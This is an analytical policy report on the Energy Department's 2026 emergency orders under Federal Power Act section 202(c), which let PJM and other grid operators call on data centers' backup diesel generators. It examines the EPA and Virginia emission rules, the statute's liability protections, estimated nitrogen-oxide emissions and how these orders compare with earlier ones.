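One exception to the ban on running engines for pay remains, and EPA drew attention to it in May 2025. According to EPA's *Use of Backup Generators to Maintain the Reliability of the Electric Grid* (2025), an owner may use the 50 hours under a financial arrangement if the local grid operator calls on the engine to prevent a voltage collapse or an overloaded line. The operator must be following a recognized reliability procedure, the power must serve the site or the local grid, and someone must record who gave the instruction and under which procedure. EPA confirmed that a Duke Energy program met these conditions. It was interpreting the existing rule "while evaluating more substantive changes" (EPA 2025).

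The exception could have covered a shortage of transmission into the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia area. It fits a region-wide shortage of generation less well, because it requires a local limit on the power lines.

A notice in EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* treats running backup generators under the spring and summer 2026 emergency orders as emergency operation, which has no hour limit and does not count toward the 50 hours. EPA had taken the same position in January.

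That interpretation is open to challenge. EPA's example of an emergency is a site that has lost its utility supply, but PJM would be telling data centers to leave a grid that was still working. The D.C. Circuit also rejected a fairly similar allowance in 2015, although it depended on a grid operator's alert rather than an order from the Secretary of Energy. Section 202(c) separately protects owners, so they do not have to rely on EPA's interpretation alone.

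EPA also proposed a rule in 2026 on public notice for minor-source permits, which data centers often use for backup diesel generators, according to S&P Global. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected in *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) that the proposal would weaken one of the few ways communities can challenge new pollution sources. Comments were due on August 21. The proposal concerns how agencies issue permits, not how long existing generators may run.

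### Virginia's stricter limits

State and local agencies issue most data centers' air permits, and their conditions can be tighter than the federal ones. Virginia DEQ compares the two sets of rules for emergency generators:

| Use | EPA | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Unlimited | Within a total of 500 hours for all purposes |
| Maintenance and readiness testing | 100 hours | Within the same 500 hours |
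| Other non-emergency running | 50 of those 100 hours | None |
| Emergency demand response | Counts as non-emergency | Counts as emergency |

A generator could therefore comply with one set of rules and break the other. If a Virginia data center ran a Tier II generator for emergency demand response, the state would count that as emergency use, but EPA would not.

Virginia defines an emergency as a "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable" event that disrupts or disconnects the main power source for reasons beyond the owner's control. The definition, as quoted in the National Law Review, includes "failure of the electric grid". An instruction from PJM to leave the grid arguably qualifies because the owner has no choice, but the grid would not yet have failed.

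Virginia has tried to deal with that gap before. A 2009 law required state regulators to write a general permit for backup generators during emergencies declared by the grid operator, using a definition compatible with the operator's own manual (Code of Virginia, 2015). Virginia DEQ later granted data centers in Loudoun County a temporary variance that treated certain PJM actions as emergencies "notwithstanding" the usual definition, which suggests that the usual definition did not clearly cover them.

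Virginia DEQ's guidance on planned power outages, *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages*, drew 411 public comments and took effect on January 3, 2026. Residents and environmentalists had worried that data centers would run their diesel generators more often, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*.

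### What Congress added in 2015

Before 2015, section 202(c) had no rule for conflicts between emergency orders and environmental law. Congress then added paragraphs (2) to (5), which appear in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a*. According to the Congressional Research Service, these paragraphs in practice put keeping the power on ahead of environmental protection, within limits.

Under paragraph (2), a conflicting order may require generation "only during hours necessary to meet the emergency and serve the public interest". It must also, to the maximum extent practicable, be consistent with environmental law and minimize harm to the environment.

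Under paragraph (3), an action "necessary to comply" with the order does not count as a violation of a federal, state or local environmental law, even if it would otherwise break that law. The government cannot penalize the owner under that law, and private groups cannot bring a citizen suit under it. The protection also covers actions taken to "voluntarily comply".

Paragraph (4) limits a conflicting order to 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Before each renewal, he must consult the federal agency with the relevant environmental expertise, which for air pollution is EPA. He must include the conditions the agency considers necessary, unless he explains publicly why a condition would prevent the order from dealing with the emergency.

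Under paragraph (5), anything a party had to do while the order was in effect remains protected even if a court later suspends, changes or sets aside the order. If PJM had directed a data center to run its generators on July 2, and a court had struck down the order a year later, the owner would not have become liable for the earlier pollution.

Under the consultation rule, Wright apparently had to consult EPA before issuing the July 3 extension, because he was renewing an order that could conflict with air-pollution rules. The extension does not mention EPA or any conditions from it. Wright may still have consulted the agency, since paragraph (4) requires publication only of the conditions, "if any". EPA may have had none to suggest, given its view that running under these orders was emergency operation.

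### The environmental paragraphs of the order

Bryson asked Wright to allow backup generation at large loads "notwithstanding any applicable environmental limitations under federal, state, or local law". Wright did not use that phrase. In extension order No. 202-26-33A, the Department of Energy instead addressed pollution in paragraphs D, E and H. Paragraph H restored the ordinary rules once the order expired.

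Paragraph D limits the generators to "the times and within the parameters" that PJM determines. Wright used this limit to address the statute's rule about necessary hours. The approach is reasonable for a last-resort measure because he could not have known on July 3 which hours PJM would need, and a fixed schedule might have let the generators run more than necessary.

The paragraph does less to minimize harm during those hours. Wright did not tell PJM to use batteries or Tier IV generators before uncontrolled diesels, or to avoid sites close to homes. A simple preference for cleaner equipment seems practicable. PJM could object that it does not choose individual sites and that an emergency leaves no time to compare their exhaust controls, but utilities could have collected that information before the summer.

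Paragraph E requires compliance with "ancillary environmental requirements", such as monitoring, reporting and recordkeeping, "to the maximum extent feasible". Wright did not define "ancillary", but his examples all concern paperwork and measurement, which implies that the main limits on emissions and running hours would not apply. PJM therefore got most of what it had asked for, but not the express waiver. An owner would still have had to record when each engine ran, and would have needed those records to prove that PJM's instruction covered that use.

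Wright's order for power plants was more explicit. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-32* (2026) cites paragraphs (2) and (3) of the statute and lists the permit limits that PJM expected plants to exceed, including those on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxide, carbon monoxide, ammonia and wastewater. It requires the plants to comply with "applicable" environmental requirements as far as practicable, whereas the backup-power order requires compliance only with "ancillary" ones.

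The extension for backup generators names no pollutants and does not cite paragraph (2) or (3). Owners would still have had the protection, because it comes from the statute. The omission matters more to the public, who could not learn from the order what the generators might emit.

### How far the protection extends

An owner who started generators after receiving PJM's instruction and stopped them when PJM allowed would have had the clearest protection. The words "voluntarily comply" may also help an owner who was unsure whether the order applied. For example, the owner of a 30-megawatt data center could have obeyed the instruction without first determining whether the site was large enough to be covered.

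An owner who started early would have been in a much weaker position. A data center that switched to its generators when PJM issued its July 2 warning, and stayed on them until PJM canceled the warning, would have run them for almost three hours without an instruction. The order required nothing of data centers until PJM directed them to act, which would have weakened any argument that this was voluntary compliance. Paragraph D also limits running to the times that PJM determines. A brief start to test the engines could probably have counted as readiness testing under the federal rules, but three hours of powering the whole site could not easily have done so.

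The owner of ACC9, the Ashburn data center whose smoke drew attention on July 3, said the site was taking part in a PJM load-reduction program, so section 202(c) did not protect it. Whether it ran its engines lawfully would depend on its permit and the ordinary engine rules, and the smoke alone does not show a violation.

Owners at sites exempt under paragraph C could not safely have relied on the protection either, because Wright wrote that the order was "not applicable" to the generators at those sites.

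Even if an owner followed PJM's instruction exactly, paragraph (3) protects the owner only from liability under an "environmental law or regulation". A neighbor might still sue for nuisance over smoke or noise, and it is unclear whether a local noise ordinance counts as an environmental law.

### Emissions from 100 megawatts for four hours

Nitrogen oxides are the main pollutants considered in most Virginia permit decisions for these generators. They irritate the lungs and, in hot, sunny weather, help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

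If data centers ran 100 megawatts of generators for four hours, they would produce 400 megawatt-hours of electricity. The table applies Virginia DEQ's emission rates to that amount, with gas turbines for comparison:

| Equipment | Nitrogen oxides per MWh | Total for 400 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Tier II diesel | 18.0 lb | 7,200 lb (3.6 tons) |
| Tier IV diesel | 1.8 lb | 720 lb |
| Low-emission gas turbine | 0.3–0.5 lb | 120–200 lb |
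| The same turbine with a catalytic system | 0.1 lb | 40 lb |

The state prints these rates as pounds "per MW", but they make sense only as pounds per megawatt-hour. Trinity Consultants' *Virginia DEQ Initiate the Process to Revise Presumptive BACT* gives the state's 2012 limit for emergency engines as 6.0 grams per horsepower-hour, which converts to about 17.7 pounds per megawatt-hour. Actual emissions would vary with the engine and its load.

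In Northern Virginia, a facility that can emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and needs a more demanding permit. Running 100 megawatts of Tier II diesel generators for four hours would emit 3.6% of that amount. If the 3.8 gigawatts of data centers that dropped off the grid on July 22 had run on uncontrolled diesel generators for four hours, they would have emitted about 137 tons of nitrogen oxides in total.

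### Emergency running and yearly limits

Many permits limit emissions or running hours over any 12 consecutive months. Suppose a site may emit 95 tons of nitrogen oxides in that period and has already emitted 93. Running under an emergency instruction might add 3.6 tons, bringing the total to 96.6. Paragraph (3) excuses the emergency running itself, but if the 3.6 tons still counted toward the limit, the owner might be unable to run ordinary tests for months afterward.

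The power company NRG Energy raised this problem after the January 2026 winter storm. Wright agreed in the Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), on February 4, that emissions, running hours and fuel burned to comply with an emergency order do not count toward rolling limits. He applied the same interpretation to January's orders for backup generators. The site in the example would stay at 93 tons and could use its remaining 2 tons for testing.

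Wright repeated the exclusion in the June 30 power-plant order, for both 12-month and 30-day averages, but left it out of the July 3 extension for backup generators. The February ruling should still apply in July, because it interprets the statute and already covers earlier backup orders with similar terms. However, a sentence restating the exclusion in the extension would have spared owners a possible dispute with state regulators.

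The interpretation is sensible, but a court might reject it. An opponent could argue that paragraph (3) protects only actions "necessary to comply", which a routine test in October is not. The department's best answer is that the paragraph also protects the owner from "any requirement" resulting from the emergency running. If that running used up the yearly allowance, a later test would put the owner over the limit because it had complied with the order.

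The exclusion should not cover everything a generator does while an order is in force. For example, a data center that tested its engines on July 6 without any instruction from PJM should have counted those hours as usual. The power-plant order, though, excludes all emissions "while this Order is in effect", which is broader than the statute's wording.

### The health objections and the danger of blackouts

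Before Wright signed the order, the Center for Progressive Reform warned that it would let data centers run highly polluting Tier 2 diesel generators without time limits or the usual environmental protections. The group said that states such as Maryland had exempted backup generators from closer review, assuming they would rarely run. It argued that repeated emergency orders would harm local health and the climate while data centers kept growing without enough clean power.

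As the group predicted, the order set no maximum number of hours, but "without time restrictions" is an overstatement because PJM could use the generators only as a last resort around a level 3 alert. The group's concern about local exposure is better supported. Diesel generators release exhaust near the ground, often close to homes, and the D.C. Circuit cited EPA findings that link pollutants from backup engines to cancer, respiratory problems and premature death.

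Hot days are also a bad time to add nitrogen oxides. In the 2015 case, Delaware's air-quality director said it was vital not to increase them, "especially on high electricity demand days". He also said that at least 90% of the pollution that kept his state from meeting air standards came from other states. Generators in Virginia could therefore affect people far from the data centers.

Data centers in Northern Virginia have an unusual concentration of diesel generators. Sierra Club counted 10,500, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts. That would be more than three-quarters of the Energy Department's estimate of unused backup capacity nationwide, so the two figures probably cover different things. Sierra Club also calculated that Amazon's permits in the area allow it to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides. This is a legal limit, and generators that are mostly idle emit far less.

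Wright was impatient with such objections in December 2025, saying "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on", according to *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026). In the order, he gave the better reason that backup generators could save lives by preventing blackouts. People who lose air conditioning in 100-degree heat can die, particularly if they are old or ill.

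The department has offered little evidence of how dangerous losing power would be in summer. In *DOE Order No. 202-26-06*, from January, Wright cited more than 200 deaths in Winter Storm Uri, the 2021 storm that caused long blackouts in Texas. That is strong evidence that losing power can kill, but it comes from days of extreme cold, while PJM was trying to avoid rotating outages that might last an hour or so for each group of customers.

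In explaining the Duke program, EPA pointed out that cutting power to an area can start every backup generator in it. In a blackout, some of the diesel exhaust that critics feared might therefore have occurred anyway, and homes would also have lost power.

At 4 kilowatts per home, moving 100 megawatts of data centers onto generators would keep the power on for 25,000 homes. Neither Wright nor the Center for Progressive Reform estimated how many deaths or illnesses would result from running the generators or from cutting off the homes. For a few hours on a very hot evening, though, cutting off the homes is probably more dangerous, so the case for using the generators is strong.

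The case weakens if data centers have to run their backup generators often. PJM received new authority over backup generators four more times between July and October, although the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much grid operators have used such generators. With repeated use, exposure to pollution would add up for people who live near the sites. If the shortage kept returning, the department and PJM would also have more time to find cleaner ways to deal with it.

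Better exhaust controls would remove much of the conflict. For permit applications from July 1, 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Permits for data centers; emission limits for certain engine-generator sets* (2026) requires new data-center generators to match Tier 4 emission levels. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026) describes similar standards in guidance that the agency revised in April. At the state's published rates, a generator that meets Tier 4 levels emits 90% less nitrogen oxide than a Tier II diesel, so the 100-megawatt example would produce 0.36 tons instead of 3.6. But owners can keep running older diesels under their existing permits.

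## How the order compares with other Energy Department grid emergency orders

The July backup-power order followed older practice in most respects. A grid operator asked for it, it concerned a few days of extreme weather, and it expired within a week. It was unusual because it covered customers' standby generators. Older orders dealt with power plants and the connections between grids, and the department seems to have issued none for standby generators until January 2026.

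The table sets the July order beside nine others. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, operates the main Texas grid.

| Order | Who asked | Who was commanded or authorized | What the order covered | In effect | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia coal units | PJM | PJM and Dominion | Two units could exceed mercury limits when needed | June 2017 to March 2019 | Unusual length |
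| Texas heat wave | ERCOT | ERCOT | 17 units could exceed pollution limits when needed | Four hours on each of two days, September 2023 | Unusual brevity |
| Campbell plant, Michigan | Apparently no grid operator | MISO and Consumers Energy | Keep a coal plant available after its closing date | 90 days at a time since May 2025 | Overrode a planned closure |
| Texas, 202-26-01 | ERCOT, after Wright's letter | ERCOT and backup generators | Run backup generators as a last resort | January 24–27, 2026 | First to cover customers' generators |
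| PJM, 202-26-06 and 06A | PJM | PJM and backup generators | The same | January 26 to February 2 | First in the PJM region |
| PJM, 202-26-23 | PJM | PJM and backup generators | The same | May 18–20 | First for hot weather |
| **PJM, 202-26-33 and 33A** | PJM | PJM and backup generators | The same | June 30 to July 7 | Paragraph A no longer named the types of site |
| PJM, 202-26-32 and 32A | PJM | PJM | Run listed power plants beyond permit limits when needed | June 30 to July 6 | Little |
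| Duke Energy, 202-26-34 | Duke | Duke | The same, for Duke's plants | July 2–6 | Little |
| PJM, 202-26-35 | PJM | PJM and backup generators | Both power plants and backup generators | July 14–21 | PJM's first combined order |

### Practice from 2000 to 2024

The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events for which the department used section 202(c) from 2000 through October 1, 2026. It describes 23 of them as weather-related, though its table labels only 22 as hurricanes, heat waves or winter storms. Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, counts as one event but led to 20 orders.

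Sixteen of the events began in the 25 years from 2000 through 2024, and the rest began in the next 21 months. Records from before 2000 are harder to compile, but one list that the Research Service cites has 29 uses, 22 of them connected with World War II.

Until 2025, a grid operator or utility typically brought the department a specific problem. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the department let one coal unit and 16 gas units exceed their limits on several air pollutants and on wastewater. The permission applied only during the four hours of highest expected demand on each of two days, and only if the grid needed the power. The Research Service found no shorter order on the department's website.

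Wright could have given PJM a similar schedule, perhaps from 4 to 9 p.m. each day, to cap the running time at every site. The July order set no such cap, but it required PJM to be close to cutting customers off, while the Texas plants needed only an ordinary reliability reason to exceed their limits during those eight hours. A strict trigger makes more sense for PJM than a fixed schedule because PJM might need the backup power outside the scheduled hours, for example if a power plant failed at 9:30 p.m.

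The Virginia orders lasted far longer. From June 16, 2017, to March 8, 2019, a span of 630 days or seven 90-day periods, the department repeatedly allowed two coal units to run beyond their mercury limits when the grid needed them. The units were needed only until a new transmission facility, then under construction, was ready.

### Orders that keep plants from closing

In May 2025 Wright began using the section to postpone plant closures, starting with the Campbell coal plant in Michigan and the Eddystone gas and oil units in Pennsylvania. He added coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado in December, and one in Florida in June 2026.

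The grid operators do not appear to have requested any of these orders delaying plant retirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. They had approved the Campbell and Eddystone closures without identifying any resulting reliability risk. But PJM issued a statement supporting the Eddystone order after Wright signed it.

The Energy Department's web page for the July backup-power order lists PJM's application first, while its page for the May 2026 Eddystone order starts with the order itself, followed by a rehearing request from environmental and consumer groups.

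These orders also require much more of the plant's owner. A plant that must stay available for 90 days needs staff, fuel and maintenance throughout, even if it rarely runs. Data centers already keep their generators ready for their own use, so the July order would have cost their owners little beyond some preparation unless PJM told them to run the generators.

On May 18, 2026, Wright signed one order keeping Campbell available for another 90 days and a second giving PJM authority over backup generators for three days. PJM had asked for that authority the day before. When Campbell's current order expires in February 2027, the plant will have been under emergency orders for 630 days, as long as the Virginia units. Unlike the Virginia orders, Campbell's are not a stopgap until a particular project is finished.

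The department has also issued long orders at a grid operator's request. PJM asked for the orders covering Wagner Unit 4, a 397-megawatt oil-fired unit in Maryland with a limit on its running hours. Power Magazine reported that Wright granted the first on July 28, 2025, for 90 days, and that PJM could exceed the limit only when the Baltimore region needed the power. The unit had about 80 permitted hours left in both July and October 2025, so it probably did not run in between. PJM (2026) wrote in a renewal request that the unit had none left by August 4, 2026. The plant's owner did not oppose the renewal.

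A Senate bill, S. 4337, would allow the department to delay a plant closure only if the grid operator requested it and nothing else could meet the emergency. These conditions would not have blocked the July backup-power order, because PJM requested it and it did not concern a closure.

### From the January letter to the May order

Wright began the backup-power program with a letter to the country's grid operators on January 22, 2026. He had told the department to prepare the orders in advance, and he invited operators to report an expected emergency "even merely by phone call". In the letter, he described using the generators before a level 3 alert, while the orders that followed also allowed their use during one.

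Wright's invitation makes it harder to say who asked for the orders, since ERCOT and PJM both opened their applications by saying they were responding to him. Still, applying seems to have been their choice. The operators in New York and New England received power-plant orders during Winter Storm Fern, but the Department of Energy's list contains no backup-power order for either.

ERCOT applied first, two days after the letter. In ERCOT's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026), its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, forecast demand of about 84,000 megawatts on the following Monday morning, above the winter record of 80,560. He asked for authority over customers that the department would identify as having backup generators. Wright granted the request the same day. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) directed both ERCOT and the "backup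 generation resources" to comply, and Wright reused that wording for PJM.

PJM and Duke Energy followed on January 26. Both already had power-plant orders for the storm, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation* (2026) describes the new orders as a second set. PJM told its customers at the time that the power-plant order, unlike the new one, applied to generators on the grid's side of the meter and could be used even when PJM was not close to a level 3 alert.

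The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), the January order for PJM, rests on a broader emergency finding than the May and July orders. In January, Wright found that an emergency existed "this winter across the continental United States". In the later orders, he limited the finding to the PJM region and to particular dates. The narrower finding is much easier to defend, especially since the Campbell ruling, because a whole winter across a whole country is hard to describe as a specific risk.

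In January, Wright also wrote that owners still had to pay any emissions fees and buy any offsets or allowances they needed. The May and July orders omit that sentence. Wright did not explain why, and owners could not tell from the omission whether he meant to excuse them from those costs or thought the sentence unnecessary.

He extended the PJM order on January 29 and Duke's on January 30. On January 31 he issued three more, to the Florida Municipal Power Agency, Lakeland Electric and the Orlando Utilities Commission. The department describes these three differently from the earlier orders. For the municipal agency and Orlando, it says certain backup units may run at full output despite pollution limits, and it does not mention a level 3 alert. Lakeland's entry refers only to "Specified Resources", but the Congressional Research Service counts Lakeland's order as a backup-power order.

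Florida may also be the only place where backup generators ran under these orders. Discussing the three Florida orders in May, the American Public Power Association wrote that backup generation "was used in February of this year". In October, the Research Service still called the extent of actual use unclear.

PJM made its next request in mid-May, when owners had taken plants out of service to prepare them for summer. In his May 17 letter, Bryson forecast peaks of about 135,000 megawatts, roughly 28,000 below the later forecast for July 2. But PJM expected 40,400 megawatts of generation to be unavailable on May 18, leaving less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves, about 4% of expected demand. In June, Bryson wrote only of "tight reserves" and gave no comparable figure.

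### What changed between May and July

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), signed on May 18, is the closest model for the July order. Paragraphs B through H of the May order and the July 3 extension are word for word the same. They cover the duty to run, the exemptions, pollution, reporting, payment and the return to ordinary law. The changes are in the other paragraphs and the supporting evidence:

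- **Sites.** In May, paragraph A still named data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites, as it had in January. The July version does not.
- **Utilities.** In May, Wright authorized PJM to call on transmission owners and distribution companies in both the opening and paragraph A. In July he kept the sentence in the opening, and paragraph A instead has PJM act "in collaboration with" them.
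- **Grounds.** The May order cites a shortage of generating facilities. Wright added transmission facilities in the July 3 extension, and changed paragraph I, on capacity resources, to match.
- **Evidence.** The May order quotes PJM's estimate of its reserves. The July extension has PJM's demand forecasts and NERC's reserve margins instead.
- **Timing.** The May order took effect when Wright signed it, while the July order and its extension each had a set start time.

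The most important change in the wording is the omission of the description of sites, which left the order's coverage less certain. The added reference to transmission improved the wording, because PJM was also worried about importing enough power into the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia area.

The May order expired at 11:59 p.m. standard time ("EST") on May 20, but the region was on daylight time. Read literally, the order gave PJM authority until 12:59 a.m. on May 21. Wright avoided the problem in July by writing "ET".

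PJM's requests changed more than the orders did. In May, Bryson asked for authority over data center customers and wanted the order to "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect them. By June, his request covered all large loads, suggested the 50-megawatt threshold, and mentioned disconnection only in a parenthesis. In the July 13 application, Bresler asked only that utilities be able to take "lawful actions" and did not mention disconnection or a threshold. PJM may have decided that it did not need explicit authority for disconnection, or that Wright would not grant it.

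The largest practical change between May and July came on June 24, when PJM added a backup-generator procedure to its emergency manual. The July order was therefore the first order for PJM that its control room could have carried out under a permanent written procedure.

### The power-plant orders of the same week

The Energy Department's two June 30 orders for PJM started and ended at the same minute, but the power-plant order added supply, while the backup-generator order would have cut demand. The department used "directs" for the power plants and "authorizes" for the backup generators, but both orders depended on PJM's judgment. Paragraph A of the power-plant order requires PJM to dispatch a listed plant if PJM "determines" that it needs the power, but PJM could decline to use backup generators even when a blackout was imminent.

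PJM could also use the power plants much earlier than backup generators. In his July 13 letter, Bresler wrote that PJM would use such plants only as needed for reliability, or when part of its region was at alert level 1.

Plant owners could tell more easily than data center owners whether an order applied to them, because PJM listed the plants' units in an exhibit and data center owners had no such list. The Department of Energy docket contains six versions of the exhibit from June 29 to July 4, including one that PJM filed at 5:15 p.m. on July 2, 40 minutes before that day's peak. PJM could add a plant by writing to the department, which could then reject the addition.

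According to Bresler, the owners of the listed plants had also not opposed the relief. It let them run and sell power when they would otherwise have had to stop. In his June 27 letter, Bryson did not say whether data center owners objected to an order to use equipment they had bought for their own protection.

The reporting and payment terms also differ. The power-plant order required PJM to report daily which plants had used the permission to exceed their limits, while the backup-generator order required a report only after PJM directed generators to run. The power-plant order has no paragraph on payment or capacity status, presumably because its plants already sell power through PJM's markets.

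Duke Energy's Order No. 202-26-34 gave the same kind of relief as PJM's power-plant order and its extension, No. 202-26-32A. But Duke both runs its grid and owns the plants, so it would itself use the order it had applied for. Duke had received similar permission for 30 hours in June.

The July 2 Duke order did not cover backup generators, although Duke had authority over them in January and received it again in September. PJM's Order No. 202-26-33 and its extension were the only grid emergency orders in force during the first week of July that covered customers' generators.

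### Later orders, from July to October

Those two documents were also the last in which Wright dealt with backup generators alone. On July 13 PJM asked for both kinds of relief in one application, and he granted both the next day in Order No. 202-26-35. Every later backup-power order on the department's list, through November 13, also covers power plants.

Combining them saves paperwork during an emergency and avoids the mismatch of early July, when PJM's authority over backup generators outlasted its power-plant order by a day. However, a reader can easily miss the backup-generator authority in a document that is mostly about power plants. Backup-generator orders were new in January, but by mid-July they had become part of a standard package.

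The next operator to use the package was the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs grids in the central and western United States. Its first order, on July 20, came later in an emergency than PJM's. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026), SPP had already issued level 2 alerts and level 3 alerts, the most serious kind, that day. On June 30, PJM had only a forecast of a shortage.

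The July 20 order expired the next day. On July 26 Wright issued another, the Department of Energy's *Southwest Power Pool, Inc. Order No. 202-26-37* (2026), for both the western and eastern areas of SPP, which cover all or part of 17 states. He extended it on August 3. With the extension, it ran from July 26 through August 10, about twice as long as PJM's longest continuous period with the authority.

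In September the requests came from PJM and Duke again:

- PJM had the authority from September 1 to 8, and again on September 17 and 18.
- Duke had it from September 3 to 8 and from September 18 to 21.

PJM obtained its last order on the list on October 12, and it covered October 13 to 16. Wright usually acted within a day of PJM's request. PJM applied for the June 30 order on June 27, and that three-day wait was its longest for any backup-power order from May onward.

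### How many backup-power orders there were

The Department of Energy list contains 20 backup-power documents from January 24 through November 13, 2026. This total counts every numbered order that covers backup generators, counts an extension separately, and counts a combined order once. It includes the three Florida orders. The documents fall into four periods:

- **January:** eight, including two extensions
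- **May:** one
- **June 30 to September 18:** ten, including two extensions
- **October:** one

Without the four extensions, the total is 16 orders, of which seven went to PJM, three to Duke, three to Florida, two to SPP and one to ERCOT. A stricter count could leave out the Florida orders, because the department's summaries do not say that those orders let a grid operator direct customers' generators around a level 3 alert. That would reduce the 20 documents to 17 and the 16 original orders to 13.

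Even the department's list may be incomplete. In both May and June, Bryson cited an amended Texas order, No. 202-26-01A, dated January 25, that has no entry of its own on the list. The totals above therefore leave it out.

The Congressional Research Service counts fewer backup-power orders for summer 2026, seven in all. It does not explain how it counted, but at least two methods give that number. One excludes three of the ten summer documents: the two extensions and PJM's September 17 order, which the Research Service classifies as a shortage of generating facilities rather than a heat wave. The other counts every document from May through August, including the May order and the extensions.

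Neither rule is obviously right, but the figure of seven is consistent with the department's list. For comparing summer totals, the count of ten documents or eight original orders is more useful, because both include September and follow a stated rule.

### Whether repeated use fits a power meant for the unexpected

PJM held authority over backup generators on about 39 of the 264 days from January 26 to October 16, or 15% of the time. This took nine documents because each covered only a short period. Wright kept the Campbell plant under emergency orders for all 264 days with far fewer documents. The number of orders can therefore be a poor measure of how much of the year the department treats as an emergency.

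The short periods also match how the emergency authority worked in Texas in 2023. PJM named specific days and gave a forecast, and PJM's authority ended when the hot weather was due to pass. Several heat waves in one summer can each cause a real emergency.

The word "unexpected", from the 1981 regulation, is harder to apply. Wright made the same finding, an "abrupt, unexpected increase in demand", for a winter storm in January, a hot week in May and a heat wave in July. The repetition suggests that he used standard wording and did not adapt it to each case.

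Of the two warm-weather orders, the one in May better fits the word "emergency." Plant owners have to do maintenance, and spring is a sensible time for it. PJM could not have known months earlier that temperatures would reach the nineties while so many plants were out. Very hot weather in early July is much less surprising, even if the exact dates and the plant failures are not predictable.

PJM seems to have become more careful about claiming a sudden increase in demand. In his July 13 application, Bresler asked Wright to find a shortage of energy and generating facilities, together with "other causes", but did not ask him to find a sudden increase. Bresler forecast a peak of about 162,700 megawatts for July 15, almost exactly what PJM had forecast for July 2, so it would have been hard to call that demand unexpected.

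The later orders need a better explanation. The Research Service does not attribute PJM's September 17 order to a heat wave, and the October order came after summer. Plants may have been out for maintenance, as in May. But owners do that work every autumn, and if it regularly leaves PJM short, PJM should plan for it without relying on emergency orders.

The department renewed the Virginia orders for almost 21 months without making them permanent. A new transmission facility was going to end the need for those orders, but there is no obvious equivalent that would end the need for PJM's backup-power orders.

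The July order fits section 202(c) reasonably well because it was short, PJM asked for it, and the danger on July 2 was real. The pattern since then fits less well. Bryson's September 1 application has the same title and opening as Bresler's in July, and PJM now has a permanent procedure that depends on Wright's approval. If PJM expects to need data centers' generators several times a year, it should arrange that through contracts or ordinary rules and keep section 202(c) for shortages those arrangements don't cover.
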